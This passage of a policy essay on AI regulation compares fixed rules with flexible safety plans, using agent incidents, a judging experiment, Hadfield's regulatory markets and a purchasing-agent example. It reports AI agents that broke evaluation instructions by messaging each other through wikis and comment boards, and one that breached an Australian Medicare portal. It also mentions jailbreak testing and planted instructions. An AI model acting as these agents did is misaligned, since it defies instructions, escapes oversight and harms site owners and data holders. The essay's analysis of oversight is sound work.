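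But outsiders found some of the incidents. Researchers documented that OpenAI's agents had been active since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had learned of the problem weeks earlier. The company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared, and that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents.

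Outside researchers then traced the agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The agents had mostly used wikis and comment boards to message each other, contrary to the instructions for the evaluation they were taking. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares this to spam rather than hacking.

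In a more serious case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For three months, the public body responsible for the data could not investigate the breach or look for others like it.

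No one knows how complete the public record of AI agent incidents is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, collects incidents from public reports, its own evaluations and a few anonymous disclosures by companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

A developer normally knows far more than a regulator about its own model, so the premise still holds as a comparison between the two. That doesn't mean the regulator should wait for the developer to share what it knows, because deployers and bystanders also hold part of the evidence. The wholesaler knows which of its suppliers are genuine, and the people who run a small forum can see when something strange is filling its pages. Coglianese and Crum point out that users, not developers, discovered many notable faults in language models. They also say that firms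 have an advantage in understanding risks "assuming they have the right incentives".

### Harms that nobody foresees

Firms' superior knowledge is less useful if nobody can know what will go wrong. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this objection to most current AI regulation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), which distinguishes risk from uncertainty. To manage a risk, a firm must be able to define the harm and estimate its probability. Howell argues that firms can do neither for generative AI, because nobody can fully predict the system or the society it interacts with. A firm could therefore complete its hazard plan honestly and still omit the harm that occurs.

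Howell would rely more on rules for particular uses and on redress after harm happens. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes a suggestion to create an insurance fund, possibly an international one, to compensate victims. Howell compares generative AI to the first motor vehicles and thinks people must accept some surprises to make progress.

This is a good objection to a plan that only lists hazards and their probabilities, because the wholesaler cannot reliably calculate the chance of a type of fraud that no one has invented. But a plan can include protections that don't depend on predicting the cause. If the agent can draw on only $5,000 from the account, it cannot pay out more than that, whatever goes wrong. Backups, a reliable off switch and a second person watching for unusual payments also help against problems no one predicted.

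Many of the agent incidents of 2026 were also less surprising than Howell's argument suggests. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice had already listed loss of control and cyberattacks as risks that developers should assess. The comparison with cars is incomplete because a fault in a popular model can affect every agent built on it in the same week, while drivers had accidents one at a time. Compensation would work for forged invoices, but not for a disaster whose damages exceeded what any fund could pay.

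### Competition and the case for waiting

Coglianese and Crum seem to treat the right incentives as a condition for flexible regulation. Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, so they want close oversight. This leaves open how strong the outside pressure on developers has to be.

Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping some safety tests. The head start is worth $100 million. Skipping the tests adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $300 billion:

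> expected cost to the developer = $20 billion ÷ 1,000 = $20 million
>
> expected cost to everyone else = $300 billion ÷ 1,000 = $300 million

The developer comes out $80 million ahead by releasing early, although the expected harm is more than three times the value of the head start. A fine would change its mind if the expected penalty exceeded $80 million. If the regulator had a one in four chance of discovering what happened, the fine would have to be more than $320 million. (All these figures are invented, but California's maximum really is $1 million per violation.)

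Reputation does put some pressure on companies. OpenAI restricted its own long-running agent after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, though no law required it to. A company that sells agents to banks has good reason to avoid a public failure, but concern for its reputation also gives it a reason to hide one. Reuters reported that OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet while facing criticism over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Liability also gives companies a reason to hide failures when disclosure would give claimants their evidence.

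Developers' voluntary safety commitments have been fragile. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its commitments in the past two years. ARI has an interest in that conclusion because it wants binding regulation, and some of the changes may have corrected commitments that made little sense. But a developer can weaken a sound commitment or correct a poor one without outside approval, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which it had done.

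The companies' own calls for limits are consistent with this picture, because a company can sincerely want a common limit that it would not adopt alone. If every developer must wait a month, most of the $100 million head start disappears, because no rival gets ahead. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, says that governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace. Its detailed proposals are less restrictive. A provision-by-provision commentary with the same title, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the evaluator OpenAI proposes could not block a deployment.

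Firms' interests can therefore be brought closer to the public's, and some developers are asking for help with this. The penalties and inspections in force at the end of 2026 don't look like enough to achieve it.

### Whether anyone can judge a safety plan

Flexible regulation depends on someone outside the firm who can tell a good plan from a bad one. An experiment on AI safety research suggests that this may be hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

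| Judgements compared | How often other researchers agreed on the better proposal |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher was strongly confident | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale | 77% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, and discussion could fix those. Others were about whether a technique would work, which a regulator would also need to know.

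The judges had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another hour for discussion. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the team also posted *TASTE*, objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. An inspector would have more time and could question the firm's staff. Comparing two research ideas from the same source can also be harder than noticing that a plan ignores forged invoices. The experiment is best read as a warning about close calls, where a plan looks competent but its safeguards may not work.

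Regulators cannot yet delegate those judgments to AI. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Regulators also need enough qualified people. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technologists. Whether that is enough depends on what they have to review. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If five developers each submitted four such cases a year, the reviews would take 80 person-months, or about seven people working full time. But if 10,000 deployers each filed a plan, reviewing them all in a year would take more than 200 people,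 even at only a week per plan.

ARI similarly separates checking whether a developer follows its own framework from judging whether that framework is good enough, and would never let a private body do the latter. It expects the government's main constraint to be "one of volume, not competence". The low agreement among researchers is a reason to doubt the claim about competence, since hiring more experts does not help much if they disagree about what works.

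For now, this premise fails on the most important point, because officials cannot reliably judge whether a serious plan is adequate. They can check that a firm follows its plan and can catch obvious gaps, such as the Nimrod's open hazards, which anyone could have counted. The same weakness is a problem for prescriptive rules, since an official who cannot tell which of two safety methods works better has no good basis for making one compulsory. Schuett and colleagues claim only that regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing detailed rules, which could be true even of a regulator that does both badly.

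### The case for clear deployment rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation is most persuasive on the narrower question of when the government may stop a release. By its account, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, without specifying its criteria. Such discretion is extremely flexible, but developers cannot prepare for it and the public cannot tell whether officials have applied it fairly.

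ARI wants a law to state who can halt a model and on what grounds. Under its blueprint, a senior official could order an immediate halt to prevent severe harm, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent harm. Officials could follow these rules without knowing the best way to train a model.

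The rest of the proposal is less rule-like than its language suggests. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, and the regulator would regularly set minimum standards for those frameworks. ARI doesn't say what the minimums should be, so someone would still have to decide how much testing is enough. Rocco reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, compares AI labs to carmakers, banks and drug companies, which have clear federal rules. Banks are an awkward example because German banks used an exact formula to reduce the capital they had to hold. But ARI's complaint that no current law requires a developer's safeguards to be *adequate* fully applies to California, where a company can comply by keeping weak promises.

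### Hadfield's doubts about both sides

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks choosing between rules and flexible duties leaves part of the problem unaddressed. Officials cannot write detailed commands for a technology whose workings are mostly secret and poorly understood. But she also objects that the flexible alternatives let private companies decide how much risk the public should bear, and that these companies lack an established science for measuring or reducing that risk. Management-based regulation was easier to start in food safety, where people already understood the hazards well.

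One of Hadfield's remedies is to license private regulators. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate. Each developer would have to hire one of several competing licensed firms, which would turn those outcomes into technical requirements and check that the developer met them. Hadfield, who designed the scheme with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, expects competition to attract money and talent to inventing better tests.

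Developers would presumably look for the least demanding regulator. Hadfield responds that a private regulator that misses the government's targets would lose its licence and all its customers. That threat works only if the government can measure the outcomes, and the worst outcomes are the hardest to measure. Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify its auditors, but that power achieved little until someone began repeating the auditors' readings to check them.

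Hadfield's proposal to register agents is easier to defend because it requires much less of the regulator. An agent doing business would carry an identity linked to a person or company that others could sue, so a supplier cheated by the wholesaler's agent would at least know where to send its claim. Anyone trading with an agent would have to check its registration, so cancelling the registration would quickly cut the agent off from legitimate customers and suppliers. Registration would do less to control agents that never buy or sell anything. For example, the volunteers who run a wiki are unlikely to check the registration of whoever is editing it.

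## Combining fixed rules with flexible duties

One law can contain both fixed rules and flexible duties. It could require a firm to register its agent, which would show who is responsible for it, and also require the firm to stop the agent paying forged invoices but let the firm work out how. Food, chemical and offshore regulators already combine the two, using a few legal devices that a regulator of agents could copy.

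### Fixed minimums beneath a plan

The simplest combination adds a few exact requirements to a duty to plan. American meat plants, for example, must meet *Salmonella* limits as well as have hazard plans. A regulator can also specify some of the plan's contents. Coglianese and Lazer contrast Massachusetts, which asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals, with the EPA's rules on chemical accidents. The EPA lists eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from first start-up to emergency shutdown, so an inspector can quickly see whether one is missing. It also requires refresher training at least every three years.

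It is difficult to decide how much detail the regulator should require in a plan. If the required contents are vague, two inspectors may judge the same plan differently, and one who is too friendly with the firm can use the ambiguity to favour the firm. But every item the regulator adds takes away some of the freedom that made planning attractive. Coglianese and Lazer suggest dividing a problem into parts, since some results may be easy to measure even when others are not.

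### Guidance that firms can depart from

The FDA put much of its detail into guidance instead of binding rules. Its 2001 HACCP guidance described controls that would probably lead to an acceptable plan. A small food processor could follow the guidance, and a processor with a better idea could use different controls if they gave "an equivalent level of assurance of safety" and it established scientifically that they were adequate.

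Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding. One reason is that equivalence is expensive to prove. Suppose the guidance recommends that employees check large payments, and the wholesaler wants to use an automatic checker instead. The regulator runs forged invoices past both:

| Test | Chance of rejecting a checker as good as the staff (both catch 80%) | Chance of accepting a worse checker (catches 70%) |
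|---|---|---|
| 200 forgeries each; the checker must catch at least as many | 48% | 1% |
| 200 forgeries each; it may catch up to 15 fewer | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 forgeries each; it may catch up to 50 fewer | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Only the largest test is fair to the wholesaler and safe for its customers. But employees would have to look for the 1,000 forgeries among many thousands of genuine invoices, and few wholesalers could afford that. The company that sells the checker could pay for one test and use the result with everyone who buys the checker.

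### Approval in advance

A regulator can approve each plan before the firm starts work, keep the plan on file without approving it, or read it only during an inspection or after an accident. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement helps most when nobody can say beforehand exactly what a good plan contains, when firms are tempted to treat planning as a formality, and when the regulator can pass on what it has learned from other firms. All three conditions apply to AI agents.

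The main argument against approving plans in advance is the workload. Approval takes staff time and doesn't remove the need to inspect firms later, so it suits a few large sites better than thousands of small ones. It can also give a bad plan official backing. The American government approved BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which included protecting walruses, although none live there. A regulator could reasonably approve plans in advance for the handful of frontier developers, and perhaps for agents that manage people's savings, but not for every wholesaler that uses an agent.

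### Expiry dates

A rule can expire on a set date unless the regulator renews it. This would help with numbers that go out of date quickly, like the hypothetical 2024 requirement for 100,000 training examples, because the regulator wouldn't have to act to remove them.

A useful rule that needs periodic renewal can lapse through inaction. From 2007, the United States required sites with dangerous chemicals to plan against theft and terrorist attack, and the government reviewed the plans. Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed.

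A safer design would let the numerical limit expire but keep the underlying duty. If a $500 approval threshold expired, the wholesaler would still have to take reasonable care over its agent's payments.

### Standards written by outside bodies

A legislature can also state a broad duty and leave a technical body to fill in the details. In the European Union, regulators presume that a firm complies with the law if it follows the official technical standard, although it may comply in another way. This gives firms certainty without requiring legislators to understand the engineering. However, the law then depends on the standards being finished on time. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties because the standards were late.

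China has moved faster. A national standards committee has turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests, according to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). A developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Developers know exactly what to aim for, but Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality and cost of the systems is still unknown.

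Companies can also gain too much influence over the standards. An earlier version of the article, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), points out that most experts on the technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization work for companies that will use the standards. The public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark accept engineers deciding how to build a steam boiler, because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but they object to a committee deciding how to measure discrimination, because that involves a political choice. By the same reasoning, a standards body could decide the format of an agent's payment log, but a public authority should decide how much of its customers' money a firm may put at risk.

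### Choosing how specific each requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding which requirements to leave loose. A policymaker takes one requirement at a time and first asks how specific it should be at most:

- How well does anyone understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do the firms' incentives match the public's?

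The policymaker then decides whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should write the detail. That depends on who has the expertise, whose incentives are sound, how often the requirement will need updating, and whether a higher authority can supervise the chosen body.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices in 2024. Three of the results show the range:

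| Practice | How specific for now | Who should add detail | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Loose | Developers, under close supervision | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Reports about models | Quite specific | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society | It is fairly clear what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security against theft of a model | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts | These experts understand sophisticated attackers, but defences specific to AI are new |

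Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since made a similar division, with exact reporting deadlines and much looser duties on safeguards.

Schuett and colleagues call their method coarse and say they are unsure exactly where each practice belongs. The answers can also conflict. A poorly understood risk favours loose wording, while a firm's incentive to cut corners favours exact wording, and the method includes no way to weigh one against the other. For safety frameworks, Schuett and colleagues choose loose wording and rely on close supervision to deal with the incentives. That works only if the supervisors can recognise a bad framework, which they cannot yet do reliably.

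### Whether the rules will ever tighten

Schuett and colleagues expect the loose requirements to tighten as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, but they acknowledge that the American nuclear industry moved in the opposite direction. Its regulator began with detailed rules, which proved burdensome and had not prevented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s it moved towards principles. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry they oversee.

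A more serious objection is that regulators may never tighten the duty into fixed rules. By the time a regulator knows enough to write a good rule, firms will have built their businesses around the loose duty and will have more money to defend it. The Department of Agriculture had decades of data on *Salmonella* when it proposed stricter limits for poultry, and it still withdrew them. Nobody has to announce that good practices have "emerged", so a regulator can put off the decision indefinitely.

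A legislature can discourage delay by writing a fallback rule into the law. In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, a ban on land disposal of the remaining waste would take effect automatically. This gave companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay a reason to want the standards on time, and the EPA issued the last of them on schedule.

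A law on purchasing agents could similarly give the regulator until 2029 to publish a minimum test for detecting forged invoices. If the regulator missed that deadline, agents would be allowed to pay only suppliers that an employee had approved. This fallback has to be strict enough to worry the industry but tolerable if it takes effect. The regulator might also rush out a weak test to meet the deadline.

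### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets," in which competing licensed regulators would write the detailed requirements for firms and could have the power to fine those that break them.

Hadfield and Clark give an example in which the desired outcome is that AI models do not help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would decide whether each testing company's work "warrants high confidence" that the best available tricks could not extract useful help from a model. The panel would rely heavily on judgement at first and add more specific measures as it learned. The developers' fees would give investors a reason to pay for better tests.

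The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how strict they are. Hadfield and Clark accept that some may compete on leniency anyway. As warnings, they cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 crisis, and the underfunded federal supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

Private regulators that cheat could lose their licences, and Hadfield and Clark hope that rival regulators will also expose them. They think a government might find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies.

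For purchasing agents, having fewer bodies to oversee would also give the government more data on each one. A wholesaler that makes 2,000 payments a quarter would need more than 37 years without a failure to show that fewer than one payment in 100,000 is unauthorised. A private regulator with 500 such clients would oversee a million payments a quarter, so it could show the same thing in less than a month if none failed. The government could then judge the regulator on its results. This evidence would be weaker if all 500 clients used the same model, because one new kind of forgery could fool them all. Someone independent would also still have to count the losses.

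Pooling data would not produce enough of it on biological attacks. There may also be too few frontier developers to support several private regulators, since Hadfield and Clark say competition among them would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. Their proposal therefore looks more promising for the thousands of firms that use agents than for the frontier developers in their example.

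American states have begun to try parts of the idea. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. An earlier version would have protected a developer from civil lawsuits if a private body had certified its system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it.

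SB 813 is a weak test of regulatory markets because no firm has to hire a verifier. The agency will choose verifiers mainly for their expertise and independence, and the law does not list harm from systems they approved as a ground for suspending them. The firm being assessed can also pay the verifier, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. That stops a firm from paying extra for a good report, but a verifier that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

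Verifiers may depend on developers for more than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

Connecticut's legislature came closer to Hadfield and Clark's design in May 2026 by approving a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify them, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Virginia has ordered a study. Illinois's AISMA requires third-party audits (DLA Piper, 2026), but an audit requirement alone does not create private regulators with their own rules. None of these measures yet provides evidence that competition produces better oversight.

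### Requirements for the purchasing agent

The wholesaler's purchasing agent would need a mixture of styles. A reasonable allocation might look like this, with invented figures:

| Matter | Requirement | Reason | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Fixed: software outside the agent enforces a daily limit and keeps it away from customers' deposits | It limits the loss whatever the cause | It often blocks genuine orders, or another limit protects as well |
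| Stop function | Fixed: an employee can halt all payments within one minute | It works against faults nobody predicted | Agents work across several firms, so one switch is not enough |
| Logs | Fixed: the firm records every attempted payment where the agent cannot alter the record | Every later check depends on it | A standards body agrees a better common format |
| Incident reports | Fixed: the firm reports an unauthorised payment within 72 hours of discovering it | Firms have reasons to delay | Trivial reports swamp the regulator, which could then set a minimum loss |
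| Forged invoices and planted instructions | Plan: the firm chooses its controls and revises them after incidents | Suppliers differ and criminals change their methods | One control proves effective at many firms |
| Ordinary ordering mistakes | Result: an inspector samples completed orders against an error limit | Mistakes are common and easy to recognise | Mistakes become too rare to count |
| Everything else | Principle: the firm takes reasonable care | No list of hazards is complete | The same dispute keeps recurring |

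The cap should apply to the day's total. Forty payments of $490 would get past a $500 limit on single payments and cost the wholesaler $19,600, but a daily cap of $5,000 would block the eleventh payment.

A single spending cap would not suit both a corner shop and a supermarket chain, but a firm that chose its own cap would be tempted to set it too high. The regulator could instead set a formula, such as twice the firm's average daily purchases over the previous quarter. A firm with a busy Christmas season could apply for a temporary increase. The legislature would only need to require a cap, and the regulator could then adjust the formula without a new law.

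The regulator could not approve every plan from thousands of wholesalers. It could keep the plans on file and read a random sample, along with the plans of firms that report losses. It could also test some firms' controls with forged invoices. It could require approval before a firm gives its agent access to customers' deposits, because a mistake would cost people who had no say in the decision.

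Incident reports would help the regulator decide when to turn part of a plan into a rule. Suppose most of the losses reported over two years began with a message asking the wholesaler to change a supplier's bank details. If firms that called the supplier on a known number lost much less than similar firms that didn't, the regulator could recommend the call in its guidance and accept equivalent checks. If the advantage held up, the regulator could make the call compulsory, with the rule expiring after three years in case criminals learn to intercept the calls.
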